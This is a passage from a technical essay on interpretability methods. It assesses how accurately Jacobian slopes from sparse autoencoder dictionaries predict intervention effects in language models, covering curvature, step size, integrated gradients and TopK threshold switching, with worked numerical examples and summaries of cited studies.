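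How much this matters depends on how close to the diagonal a pair has to be. The paper writes the criterion as $|\Delta v_i| \approx |J_{ij}|$ and gives no tolerance. Consider two invented pairs:

| Slope | Actual change | Error | Error relative to the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0007 | 0.0014 | 0.0007 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 10% |

The first pair agrees within an absolute tolerance of 0.01 but not within 20% of the slope, while the second agrees only within 20% of the slope. On a plot whose axes run to 0.3 or more, the first pair would look perfect even though its slope was wrong by a factor of two.

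The same problem affects the other measurements. A curve whose slope doubles from 0.001 to 0.002 over a range of 5 has an average second derivative of only 0.0002, which a histogram would show as zero. The paper doesn't give the criterion for calling a swept curve straight. If the criterion is absolute, very flat curves almost always pass.

This complicates the finding that JSAEs have more linear curves than ordinary SAEs. If the penalty only shrank a curve to a fifth of its height, the curve's departures from a straight line would shrink by the same factor, and under an absolute criterion it might move from "other" to "linear" without changing shape. To separate shrinking from straightening, one could compare JSAE and ordinary SAE pairs with slopes of the same size, or divide each curve by its total rise before classifying it.

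The use of absolute values is a smaller weakness. The curve $v = 0.1\,(u - 2.25)^2 + 1$ has slope 0.05 at $u = 2.5$, so subtracting 1 from $u$ should lower $v$ by 0.05. It instead raises $v$ by 0.05, because the curve turns upward again below 2.25. The pair would still lie on the diagonal, since the two changes have the same absolute value. Curves like this are probably rare, given how few of the swept curves fell into the third class, but comparing signed values would show whether any occur, with no extra computation.

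A typical upstream feature has only a small effect on each neuron, which is an independent reason to expect many straight curves. This reasoning is weakest for the pairs of most interest, those with large slopes. If a large slope comes from a few neurons with large in-weights, a sweep changes their pre-activations substantially. With an in-weight of 0.5, changing the upstream feature by 2.5 changes the pre-activation by 1.25, which can take GELU's derivative from 0.5 to about 1.12. If the large slope comes from many neurons with small in-weights, the curve should stay close to straight. We can't determine which case is typical from a random sample dominated by tiny slopes.

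### What a test of large slopes would add

Even with 97.7% agreement, the slopes could in principle be wrong for every edge in a circuit diagram, because a diagram shows a few strong edges rather than a random sample of pairs. Each token has 1,024 active pairs, so the 2.3% that disagree amount to about 24 pairs per token. A diagram might well show fewer edges than that for one layer on one token.

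The scatter plots make this extreme case unlikely. Most of the pairs off the diagonal have slopes near zero, so nobody would draw them as strong edges. On Pythia-70M, the remaining pairs are the outliers, about 40 out of 10,000. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 pairs had slopes large enough to appear in a diagram. If all 40 outliers were among them, 20% of the edges would have the wrong strength. The figure of 200 is invented, and the true error rate could be much lower. Farnik and colleagues could find it from their existing data by calculating the relative error for pairs with slopes above 0.01, above 0.1 and so on.

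The near-zero cluster causes a different error, since a diagram based on slopes would leave those edges out. The cluster holds about 210 of the 10,000 pairs. Suppose another 300 pairs, all on the diagonal, had equally large changes downstream. Then the diagram would omit 210 of the 510 large effects, or 41%. A test restricted to large slopes wouldn't detect any of these omissions, so one would also have to select the pairs with large changes and count how many had a large slope.

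Each curve and each point in the scatter plot changes one feature in one context, so neither selection would show whether the effects of several features add up. Even if every curve were straight, the function could still contain products of features. A direct test would remove, say, five upstream features together and compare the downstream change with the sum of the five predictions. If the two matched for large changes and many different groups of features, "approximately linear" would fairly describe the layer around that token as well as its one-feature curves.

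### Rescaling and the count of large slopes

Linearity matters because Farnik and colleagues want to use small slopes as evidence of a sparse computation, in which each downstream feature depends on only a few upstream ones. If the curves are straight, a slope near zero means that the upstream feature has almost no effect, so a Jacobian with few large entries means few real connections. They acknowledge that a sparse Jacobian doesn't guarantee a sparse computation in general.

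This inference also needs a sound way to measure how sparse a Jacobian is. Slopes between active features are almost never exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues count the slopes above a small cutoff such as 0.01. *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, the forum post that announced the method, acknowledges that the L1 penalty distorts this count by shrinking slopes overall, so fewer pass the cutoff even if their relative sizes stay the same.

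A commenter on the post, jacob_drori, raised a similar objection to another result. Farnik and colleagues had compared trained Pythia models with copies whose weights they had randomized. The trained models had fewer slopes above the cutoffs, and JSAEs improved on ordinary SAEs by more in the trained models. Farnik and colleagues took this as evidence that training produces sparse computation. But if training only multiplied the MLP's output by a small constant, every slope would shrink by the same factor and fewer would exceed the cutoffs, even though each downstream feature would still depend on the same upstream features in the same proportions.

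The paper's answer to this kind of objection uses $L_p$ norms. It treats the Jacobian as one long list of numbers and computes

$$\|J\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

for several values of $p$. Every entry counts in proportion to its size when $p = 1$. As $p$ grows, the largest entries count for more and more, and the $L_\infty$ norm is simply the largest entry. If a Jacobian merely shrinks, all its norms fall by the same factor. If it becomes sparser while keeping its few large entries, the low norms fall and the high ones stay about the same.

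An invented Jacobian with one slope of 0.3 and 1,023 slopes of 0.015 shows the difference:

| | Slopes above 0.01 | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_4$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,024 | 15.6 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All slopes cut to a fifth | 1 | 3.1 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Only the small slopes cut to a fifth | 1 | 3.4 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The last two rows have the same count above 0.01 and close $L_1$ norms. Only the higher norms distinguish the Jacobian that has shrunk from the one that has become sparser.

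Farnik and colleagues averaged over a million tokens on layer 4 of Pythia-70M and found that the penalty made the Jacobian slightly smaller, but mostly made it sparser. This is a good answer for the comparison between JSAEs and ordinary SAEs, but it doesn't settle the comparison between trained and random models. Farnik agreed in the comments that the latter needed more data, and added that it wasn't a central claim of the paper.

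jacob_drori also suggested reporting a quantity that rescaling leaves unchanged, such as the ratio of the $L_1$ and $L_2$ norms. Farnik replied that the $L_2$ norm depends too much on the many small entries, and preferred dividing by the $L_4$ or $L_\infty$ norm. In the original form of the invented Jacobian, for example, the small slopes supply about 72% of the sum of squares behind the $L_2$ norm, but less than 1% of the sum of fourth powers behind the $L_4$ norm.

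Another part of the objection is harder to answer. If one stretched the model's activations along the direction of a single downstream feature and retrained the SAEs, that feature's activations would grow, and so would every slope into it, while the slopes into other features would stay the same. No norm of the whole matrix can correct for this, because only one row's scale has changed. As jacob_drori put it, a measure of sparsity shouldn't depend on the choice of basis for the model's activations.

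Measuring proportional changes is one way to handle changes of scale in individual features. The ratio $J_{ij}\,u_j / v_i$ is the percentage change in the downstream feature for a 1% change in the upstream one, and rescaling either feature doesn't change it. It can rank pairs very differently from the slope. The contraction pair and the "there" pair have similar peak slopes, about 0.40 and 0.33. But in one of the contraction examples, where the upstream activation peaks at 19.4 and the downstream one at 6.2, the ratio is about 1.25, while in the sentence about fishing line it is about 0.04. The ratio can exceed 1 because other features and the biases may lower the downstream activation. The ratio becomes unreliable when the downstream activation is close to zero.

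A straight curve stays straight when rescaled, so the objection doesn't directly undermine the sweep results. It does apply to any absolute tolerance used to decide which curves are straight or which pairs lie on the diagonal.

### Cutting connections instead of counting slopes

Another way to test for sparse computation is to remove connections and see how much the model's predictions change. Fillingham and colleagues did this in a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare:

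1. They ranked every pair of features with integrated gradients, which average the slope along a path to the actual activations instead of using it at one point.
2. They kept the strongest $n$ connections. For each downstream feature, they set all unconnected upstream features to zero and recomputed its activation.
3. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from those of the original model.
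4. They repeated this for many values of $n$ and took the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area means that fewer connections are enough to preserve the model's behavior.

Compared with ordinary TopK SAEs, JSAEs reduced the area by 24.5% and 9.6% in the two middle layers but increased it by 14% in the last layer. In the first layer they increased it about sevenfold, with a very large uncertainty. Fillingham and colleagues attribute that result to a poorly tuned penalty, and the first layer's area was tiny anyway. The total area across all four layers fell by 8.5%.

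This test is more demanding than the scatter plot because it sets many features to zero together, so thresholds and interactions both affect the result. The result also depends on reconstruction quality, because the test compares against the original model's predictions, and a JSAE that reconstructs slightly worse would lose some of its advantage. Even so, the gain is small for a method that sharply reduces the number of large slopes in Pythia. In this toy model, at least, smaller slopes reduced the number of connections needed only modestly, and only in the middle layers.

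## Step size: how far from the starting point a slope can be trusted

A slope describes a curve at a single point, but researchers also use it to predict what happens when they remove a feature altogether. At the median upstream activation in Farnik and colleagues' data, that is a step of 2.5. If the curve bends, the prediction gets worse as the step grows, even when the same features stay active throughout. (Features that switch on or off cause a separate kind of error.)

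### The Taylor prediction and its remainder

Let $f$ be the curve of one downstream feature against one upstream feature in a fixed context, and let $s$ be the change in the upstream feature. Taylor's theorem gives

$$f(u+s) = f(u) + f'(u)\,s + R, \qquad |R| \le \tfrac12 M s^2$$

The first-order prediction of the change is $f'(u)\,s$, the slope times the step. The remainder $R$ is the error of that prediction, and $M$ is the largest absolute second derivative between $u$ and $u+s$. Halving the step halves the prediction but divides the bound on the error by four.

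For a GELU layer, putting GELU's largest curvature, about 0.8, into the earlier formula for the second derivative gives a bound that depends only on the in-weights $r_\ell$ and out-weights $w_\ell$:

$$|R| \le 0.4\,s^2 \sum_\ell |w_\ell|\,r_\ell^2$$

The bound is usually loose, because it assumes that every neuron bends as sharply as GELU can and that no two bends cancel.

### One GELU neuron

Suppose an upstream feature acts through a single neuron whose in-weight and out-weight are both 1. The neuron's pre-activation is 1, made up of 2.5 from the feature and −1.5 from everything else. GELU's slope at 1 is 1.083. The table compares the slope's prediction with the true change when we remove part or all of the feature's contribution.

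| Contribution removed | Predicted change | True change | Error relative to true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.271 | −0.261 | 4% |
| 0.5 | −0.542 | −0.496 | 9% |
| 1 | −1.083 | −0.841 | 29% |
| 2.5 | −2.71 | −0.94 | 188% |

The prediction for removing the whole feature is almost three times too large. GELU flattens below zero, so most of the output is lost by the time the pre-activation reaches zero, and the rest of the step changes little.

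When the feature is added rather than removed, even the sign of the prediction is wrong. Without the feature, the pre-activation is −1.5. GELU dips slightly below zero before it rises, and at −1.5 it is still falling, with a slope of −0.127. Multiplying this slope by the feature's contribution of 2.5 predicts a change of −0.32, but the true change is +0.94. A researcher who measured only this slope would conclude that the feature weakly suppresses the neuron's output.

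### Spreading the feature over many neurons

Suppose the same feature instead acts through 100 neurons, each with a pre-activation of 1 and with in-weights and out-weights of 0.1. The slope is still 1.083, because $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$. But removing the feature now lowers each pre-activation by only 0.25, which is the first row of the table. The prediction is still −2.71 and the true change is −2.61, so the error falls from 188% to 4%.

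If $n$ neurons share a feature equally and the slope stays the same, the bound on the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Some of the remaining error may cancel between neurons. This is one reason to expect good agreement for moderate steps, such as the 97.7% that Farnik and colleagues found for a step of 1.

Spreading helps less when several features change together. If ten features each contribute 0.25 to the same neurons, removing all ten moves each pre-activation by 2.5 again.

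### Tangent, secant and frozen-gate coefficients

Three different numbers can stand for "the effect per unit" of a feature, and papers don't always make clear which one they use.

The tangent slope is the Jacobian entry at the starting point.

The secant is the true change in the output divided by the step in the input. It depends on both ends of the step, and measuring it directly requires changing the input and rerunning the computation.

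The frozen-gate coefficient comes from writing GELU as a product, $\text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, so it rises from 0 to 1 and works like a gate on $z$. Holding the gate at its current value makes the function linear in $z$, with coefficient $\Phi(z)$.

| Step | Tangent slope | Frozen-gate coefficient | Secant |
|---|---|---|---|
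| From 1, remove 0.25 | 1.083, predicts −0.27 | 0.841, predicts −0.21 | 1.045, true change −0.26 |
| From 1, remove 2.5 | 1.083, predicts −2.71 | 0.841, predicts −2.10 | 0.377, true change −0.94 |
| From −1.5, add 2.5 | −0.127, predicts −0.32 | 0.067, predicts +0.17 | 0.377, true change +0.94 |

The tangent slope is best for the small step. The frozen-gate coefficient is closer for both large ones, though still far off.

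The frozen gate is attractive because it splits the neuron's output exactly. At a pre-activation of 1, the gate and the output are both 0.841. The feature's share is $0.841 \times 2.5 = 2.10$ and the share of everything else is $0.841 \times (-1.5) = -1.26$, which add up to 0.84. The tangent slope of 1.083 does not split the output exactly, since multiplying it by the pre-activation gives 1.083 instead of 0.841.

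However, removing the feature does not lower the output by 2.10, because the gate also changes. It falls from 0.841 to 0.067, which shrinks the contribution from everything else from −1.26 to −0.10. The output loses 2.10 from the feature and regains 1.16 from the rest, for a net change of −0.94. The exact decomposition divides up the output that the neuron produced, while an intervention also changes how much of the other inputs gets through. For a large change, freezing the gate gives the exact result when the change takes the whole pre-activation to zero, since GELU is zero there.

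### Exact decompositions of whole models

The same method works on a whole transformer. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze the nonlinear factors in the activation functions, normalization and attention of several open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. For a given text, the resulting matrices reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. The ordinary Jacobian, multiplied by the same input, did not reproduce it. But matrices computed for one text do not reproduce the output for other inputs, even nearby ones.

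Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find circuits in Llama 3.1 8B by freezing the gate in SiLU (a nonlinearity much like GELU), the denominator in the normalization, and the attention pattern at their current values. This changes the derivatives but not the model's output on the text. Where a gated MLP multiplies two numbers, they halve the derivative for each factor so that the contributions add up to the product. For $2 \times 3 = 6$, each factor gets a contribution of 3. Setting either factor to zero would remove all 6, so here too the decomposition is exact but doesn't give the effect of an intervention.

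Arora and colleagues use these contributions only to choose neurons, then test the choice on the original model. For subject-verb agreement, they kept the highest-ranked neurons and set the others to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's performance. Their ranking also beat one based on slopes averaged over ten points, with one backward pass instead of ten. This is good evidence that frozen coefficients can identify important neurons, but it doesn't test whether they accurately estimate the size of each neuron's effect.

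In a second test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues sorted 23 high-ranking neurons into six groups by their apparent roles and rescaled the activations of one group at a time. Rescaling changed the model's top answer for five groups, but not for the group representing the general concept of a state, at any strength they tried.

Frozen coefficients can still estimate the effects of large changes much better than tangent slopes. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared both with activation patching, which measures the true effect of replacing an activation with its value on another text. They used 100 pairs of texts, and the task was to work out who receives an object in a sentence. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, estimates from frozen coefficients had a correlation of 0.956 with the true effects, compared with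 0.006 for estimates from ordinary gradients.

The result doesn't isolate GELU, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also froze the normalization and attention in every later layer. A high correlation also doesn't rule out errors of scale, since the correlation would be 1 even if every estimate were twice the true effect.

### Averaging slopes along the way

The secant slope over a step equals the average of the tangent slopes along it. Integrated gradients average slopes along a path, so they can be more accurate than a single slope. In the one-neuron example, averaging the slopes at the midpoints of five equal segments gives a change of −0.94, which is correct to two decimals.

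Marks and colleagues compared estimated and true effects for features in Pythia-70M on 30 sentences, as part of their work on feature circuits. Estimates from a single slope were poor mainly in the first MLP and the early residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output), where they tended to underestimate effects. Averaging the slope over ten points along the path improved the estimates considerably.

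They don't explain why the early layers were worse. One possible reason is that a change there passes through more nonlinear steps before reaching the output. Another is that the slope is too small if the starting point is on a flat stretch of the curve, as in the example that starts at −1.5.

Their ten points include the far end of the step but not the starting point. In the one-neuron example, this rule gives −0.79 instead of −0.94, so the placement of the points matters as well as their number. Averaging also takes more computation, and the extra amount grows with the number of points and with the depth of the model, because features that feed into one another need separate runs.

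*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) instead adds the next Taylor term, half the second derivative times the square of the step. This correction usually helps, but it can overshoot or move the prediction in the wrong direction. In the one-neuron example, it improves the predicted change from −2.71 to −1.95 when the feature is removed. When the feature is added, the true change is +0.94, and the correction worsens the prediction from −0.32 to −0.42.

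The same happened in real models. Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a share of the range of true effects. Their multi-step version splits the change into five smaller steps and corrects each one.

| Model, on the same task | Slope only | One second-order step | Five second-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
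| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

They also propose using the ratio of the second-order term's size to the first-order prediction's size as a warning sign. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. In the one-neuron example, removing the feature gives a ratio of 0.28, so the rule would narrowly miss a prediction that is nearly three times too large.

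### Does the error come from the neuron or from later layers?

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error in first-order estimates comes from the network downstream of the component, rather than from curvature at the component. If so, we could learn little from their results about the step across one MLP. But their figures for single neurons are evidence against that conclusion.

In Pythia-2.8B, estimates based on the slope at a neuron's pre-activation had a median error of 35.4%, compared with 6.2% for estimates based on the slope at the same kind of neuron's output. Replacing a neuron's pre-activation with its value on another text gives the neuron the same output as replacing that output directly, so both interventions have the same true effect. The pre-activation slope has to approximate only one extra step, the neuron's own GELU, so GELU seems to cause most of the error for neurons.

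The paper's argument for downstream causes rests partly on a near-zero correlation between GELU's second derivative and the second derivative of the final result. But GELU's curvature matters only in proportion to how much the final result depends on that neuron. The local estimate the paper describes omits this factor, so we should expect a weak correlation.

Zhang and Wang also tested about 2,500 SAE features at each of two layers in GPT-2 Small, comparing first-order estimates with the true effects of replacing each feature's activation. The correlation was at least 0.9996 at both layers. This fits the idea that a slope is reliable when the change is spread over many neurons, although a few features with large effects could account for much of the correlation.

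### Steering features by increasing amounts

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) contains the most direct test of step size. Its main question is whether the features that correlate with a behavior are also the ones that change it when edited. Answering this required knowing how well a gradient predicts the effect of an edit.

They tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model and prompts from tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. For each feature, they added a multiple of its decoder direction to the model's internal vector at the last token of the prompt, then subtracted the same multiple in a separate run. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer.

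The edit affects this outcome through more than one MLP. In GPT-2, for example, the edit comes before the seventh of twelve layers, so its effect passes through six MLPs as well as attention and normalization. The results therefore don't measure how far a slope holds across a single MLP, where the range could be wider or narrower.

Guo and colleagues tested 380 feature-task pairs using small steps, a quarter of the standard deviation of the feature's score. The gradient predicted the correct direction for every pair, and in each model the median ratio of measured to predicted effect was between 1.000 and 1.001.

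They then tried steps as large as the feature's highest activation on the test prompts, mainly on 756 pairs chosen by a statistical test of importance. The gradient predicted the direction of the effect correctly for 95% to 98% of pairs, depending on the model. The measured effect per unit differed from the gradient by more than half the gradient's size for 4% to 24% of pairs. With steps five times as large, that share rose to between 65% and 74%. Steps that large are also far outside the feature's normal range, and they changed the model's top choice for the first answer token in 30% to 68% of cases across GPT-2 and the other models.

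The agreement at a step of one maximum activation may overstate how well the slope predicts the effect of removing a feature. Guo and colleagues divided the difference between the two runs by twice the step, which cancels the second-order error because it has the same sign in both directions. In the one-neuron example, adding and subtracting 2.5 gives an average effect of 0.72 per unit. This is within 50% of the tangent slope of 1.083, so the neuron would pass their test. Removing 2.5 gives a secant slope of 0.377, which would fail it.

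Their ablation experiments avoid this problem because they change each feature in one direction only, by setting it to zero. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient gave the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, averaged over tasks.

Guo and colleagues also removed whole sets of features, first at reduced strength. In all four models, the error grew roughly with the square of the strength, as Taylor's theorem predicts for small steps. Gemma-2-9B was the only model in which interactions between the features made up more than half of the error at full strength.

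## Thresholds: when the downstream feature switches on or off

A small enough change leaves the set of active features unchanged, so the Jacobian doesn't show how close a feature is to switching on or off. The slope into an inactive feature is zero even just below its threshold, and the slope into an active feature is the same whether the feature is far above its threshold or about to switch off. The error from GELU's smooth curvature shrinks quickly as the step gets smaller. When a feature's activation jumps as it switches, the error is about the same size however small the step that triggers it, and smaller steps only make these switches rarer.

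### Three features competing for two places

Suppose a TopK dictionary keeps $k = 2$ features, and three features have pre-activations of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.9. The first two are active. An upstream intervention lowers the second pre-activation by 0.3 and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Feature | Pre-activation | Activation | Change predicted from slopes | True change in activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
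| First | 3.0, stays at 3.0 | 3.0, stays at 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 2.0, falls to 1.7 | 2.0, falls to 0 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| Third | 1.9, stays at 1.9 | 0, rises to 1.9 | 0 | +1.9 |

The predicted pre-activations are exactly right, but two of the three predicted activations are badly wrong. The error vector is 92% as long as the vector of true changes, so using the slopes is little better than predicting no change. If the intervention had lowered the second pre-activation by 0.05 instead, the slopes would have given exact predictions.

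A feature can also switch off when its own pre-activation doesn't change. If the intervention had raised the third pre-activation by 0.2 and left the second alone, the third feature would have replaced the second. The second feature's activation would again have fallen from 2.0 to 0, but its local slope would have been exactly zero.

Second derivatives don't help, because the activation is smooth on both sides of the jump. Zhang and Wang leave the encoder's selection rule out of their second-order correction and name it as future work. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source package that draws circuit diagrams for transcoders, has a related limitation. It computes effects only from features that are non-zero on the prompt, so a feature that an intervention would switch on has no outgoing edges in its diagrams, though users can also set features to new values and rerun the model.

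### The pairs off the diagonal

In the scatter plot for Pythia-70M, 2.1% of the sampled pairs fall in the cluster with near-zero slopes and large changes. The curves that Farnik and colleagues plotted for these pairs typically have a jump, and the token's actual upstream activation lies close to the jump on the active side, so subtracting 1 from that activation crosses the jump.

This accounts for the large changes but not for the near-zero slopes. If the slope is 0.001, subtracting 1 moves the downstream feature's pre-activation by about 0.001, which would rarely carry it across a fixed threshold. More likely, the upstream change raises some other feature, which then pushes the downstream feature out of the top 32. The resulting curve is nearly flat while the downstream feature is active and then drops to zero. Farnik and colleagues found such steps among their curves.

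The 2.1% is a share of pairs, so it understates how often interventions switch features off. Each intervention acts on 32 active downstream features, so an average of about 0.67 features switch off per intervention. If no intervention switches off more than one feature, about two-thirds of interventions change the active set. The plot also omits features that switch on, because both features in each sampled pair were active before the intervention.

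The 210 pairs in the cluster could account for much of the total effect, even though they are few. The average pair in the same layer has an absolute slope of about 0.013, so subtracting 1 from the upstream feature changes the downstream feature by about 0.013. Across the 9,750 pairs on the diagonal, these changes add up to roughly 130. If the downstream feature fell by 1 in each pair in the cluster, the changes would add up to 210. The drop of 1 is an assumption, but by this estimate the cluster's total would exceed the diagonal's if its average drop were more than about 0.6. The estimate also relies on an average slope that gives rare and common pairs equal weight.

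### How often removing a feature changes the selection

Li measured switching directly, including the features that switch on. The dictionaries describe the residual stream between layers, so the step from one dictionary to the next includes attention, normalization and the skip path as well as the MLP. Li used five public pairs of TopK dictionaries for small Pythia models, one public pair with ReLU, and eight new pairs trained for the study. For each pair, Li took one token from each of 512 text sequences, scaled each active upstream feature, one at a time, to 0, 0.5 or 0.9 of its value, and recomputed the features at the next layer.

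On the public TopK pairs, removing one upstream feature changed the set of active downstream features in 74% to 89% of cases. Halving it changed the set in 56% to 71% of cases, and lowering it by a tenth changed the set in 19% to 25%.

Li explains these rates by the margin, how far a feature's pre-activation must move, with all others fixed, before the feature switches. The margin is the feature's pre-activation minus the highest inactive one if the feature is active, or minus the lowest active one if it is inactive, so inactive features have negative margins. If the pre-activation to be subtracted is below zero, Li subtracts zero instead, because these dictionaries never keep negative values. In the example with three features, the margins are 1.1, 0.1 and −0.1.

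Real margins can be very small. The inactive feature nearest the cutoff typically fell short by only 0.008 to 0.018. Only 16 of the 32,768 features can be active at once, so some inactive feature is nearly always just below the cutoff.

When removing a feature changed the selection, the features that switched on or off made up 73% to 84% of the squared size of the downstream change, on average. In the ReLU dictionaries they made up only 5%, although removing a feature moved at least one downstream feature across zero in 69% of cases. ReLU activations rise continuously from zero, so crossing the threshold causes little change by itself. The ReLU dictionaries came from a different library and had different training settings, so this is a single, uncontrolled comparison.

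### Predicting pre-activations first and selecting afterwards

In the example, the slopes gave the right pre-activations and the mistake came from keeping the old selection. This suggests predicting the pre-activations of all downstream features, active or not, and then applying the selection rule again. Let $p$ and $a$ be the current pre-activations and activations, and $\widehat{\Delta p}$ the predicted changes in the pre-activations. The usual prediction and Li's alternative, the margin graph, are

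$$\hat{a}_{\text{usual}} = a + \widehat{\Delta p}\ \text{(active features only)}, \qquad \hat{a}_{\text{margin}} = \text{TopK}(p + \widehat{\Delta p})$$

For an MLP, the slope of a pre-activation comes from the same chain-rule formula as before, without the last step that sets inactive features to zero.

If the layer is affine along the step, meaning that its output moves in a straight line at a constant rate, the predicted pre-activations are exact. The margin graph then gives the right activations, including every switch, so all of its error comes from curvature. The usual prediction can be wrong even on an affine layer, as it is in the example.

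Li divided the size of each prediction's error by the size of the true change, so that 0 is perfect and predicting no change scores 1. These are medians over all the interventions at each strength:

| Dictionaries | Feature removed: usual / margin | Halved: usual / margin | Lowered by a tenth: usual / margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.739 / 0.121 | 0.702 / 0.042 | 0.017 / 0.010 |
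| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7, TopK | 0.774 / 0.032 | 0.759 / 0.016 | 0.007 / 0.005 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4, ReLU | 0.075 / 0.022 | 0.027 / 0.011 | 0.003 / 0.002 |

The results for the smallest change look good partly because they are medians. Lowering a feature by a tenth changes the selection in less than a quarter of cases, so the median can be excellent even if the Jacobian predicts badly in all of those cases.

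Updating the cutoff matters as much as predicting the pre-activations. In a control, Li predicted every pre-activation but compared it with the cutoff from before the intervention. On the first pair in the table, with all three strengths pooled, the median error was 0.516, compared with 0.564 for the usual prediction and 0.033 for the margin graph. In the three-feature example, the old cutoff is 2.0, so the control correctly drops the second feature at 1.7 but wrongly keeps out the third at 1.9.

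Margins and slopes together identify the features that switch on much better than either does alone. Li had each method select as many inactive features as actually switched on. Choosing the features closest to the cutoff was right 43% of the time, and choosing those with the largest predicted rise was right 2.6% of the time. Ranking by predicted pre-activation, which combines the two, was right 85% of the time.

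### When a predicted switch is certain

Real layers curve, so predicted pre-activations have errors of their own. Li bounds them with a version of Taylor's theorem. If the upstream feature changes by $s$ and its decoder column has length 1, the error in downstream feature $i$'s pre-activation is at most

$$\varepsilon_i = \tfrac12\,\|e_i\|\,L\,s^2$$

Here $\|e_i\|$ is the length of the feature's encoder row, and $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the layer's Jacobian changes along the step. A longer encoder row magnifies any error in the layer's output. For an affine layer, $L = 0$ and there is no error.

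The theorem also guarantees that a feature's predicted state, active or inactive, is correct if its predicted margin exceeds its own $\varepsilon_i$ plus the largest $\varepsilon$ on the other side of the cutoff. In the example, the predicted pre-activations of the second and third features are 1.7 and 1.9, a gap of 0.2, so the two features must swap places if every $\varepsilon$ is below 0.1.

In practice nobody knows $L$ exactly. Li estimated it from the Jacobian at three points along each step and also rejected steps above a certain size. None of the roughly 668 million predictions that passed this check were wrong. Most were easy cases, though, because nearly all features are inactive and many are far below the cutoff. When the intervention removed an upstream feature completely, the check could confirm only 6% to 29% of the downstream features predicted to be active.

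### What the better prediction costs

The closest competitor to the margin graph is integrated gradients with the selection applied again at the end, which removes most of the curvature error. With five points, this method needs five derivative calculations for each intervention, while the margin graph needs only one per upstream feature and can reuse it for every intervention strength.

Li compared the speed of both with that of rerunning the layer, on an NVIDIA A100 data-center GPU and an Apple M4 chip. The times are medians in milliseconds for all the interventions on one token of the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4. The errors are pooled across the three strengths.

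| Method | Median error | A100, 48 interventions | A100, 768 | M4, 48 | M4, 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prediction | 0.564 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 24.1 | 24.4 |
| Margin graph | 0.033 | 10.3 | 12.4 | 33.1 | 41.1 |
| Integrated gradients, five points, selecting again | 0.00003 | 10.7 | 21.5 | 71.7 | 209.1 |
| Rerunning the layer | 0 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 29.1 | 58.3 |

On the A100, rerunning the layer was the fastest method at every number of interventions tested, and it has no error. On the M4, the margin graph was faster from 192 interventions onward. These models are small and the interventions cover only one layer, so the fastest method could differ for a larger model or a longer path. For a single MLP, it should be hard to find a faster method than rerunning, because calculating a derivative in one direction takes about as many matrix multiplications as running the MLP.

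The margin graph is also less reliable when several features change at once. It adds up the separate predictions for each feature, which ignores how the features interact. On the same pair, its median error was 0.347 for removing two features and 0.670 for removing all 16. For all 16, the usual prediction did slightly better, at 0.631. Integrated gradients had errors of 0.0004 for two features and 0.124 for all 16.

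### Switches matter less for the model's output

Although switches dominate the change in feature activations, the model's output may depend on them much less. Li tested this with prompts in which Pythia-70M had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject. For each intervention, Li wrote the predicted downstream features back into the model and compared the resulting change in its preference for the correct verb with the true change. The average errors over 4,893 interventions, in logits (the model's raw scores for each word), were:

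| Downstream features written into the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Usual prediction | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| True activations after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

Even the true activations did worse than assuming no change, so the margin graph's inaccuracy can't be the main problem. The test is flawed because it changes the features but keeps the old reconstruction error, the part of the vector that the dictionary doesn't capture. When a feature's pre-activation falls from 2.0 to 1.7 and the feature drops out, the model's vector changes only a little in that direction, and what remains of the feature's contribution moves into the reconstruction error. By keeping the old error, the test removes far more from the vector than the intervention did.

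The features that switched on or off produced a change in the model's vector 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual total change, and a shift in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess. The features that switched on accounted for only 8% of the intervention's effect on verb choice. These results come from one task and one pair of dictionaries, but the mechanism should apply wherever a selection rule is discontinuous.

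The dictionary causes the abrupt switching, since the layer's own output changes smoothly. Reapplying the dictionary's selection rule is the right way to predict which features it will list as active, but when predicting what the model will do, it is best to apply the rule only at the end. Li predicted across two layers and got a median error of 0.999 when converting to features and selecting again in the middle, compared with 0.053 when keeping the full vector until the last dictionary.

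Dictionaries trained from different random seeds also differ most near the cutoff. Li tried to rebuild one dictionary's table of slopes from another's. The slopes for all of the second dictionary's features recovered 85% of the table (by squared size), while those for only its active features recovered 47%. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference. A missing edge in a diagram may therefore mean only that a feature fell just below the cutoff in one training run.

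### Shared cutoffs and separate thresholds

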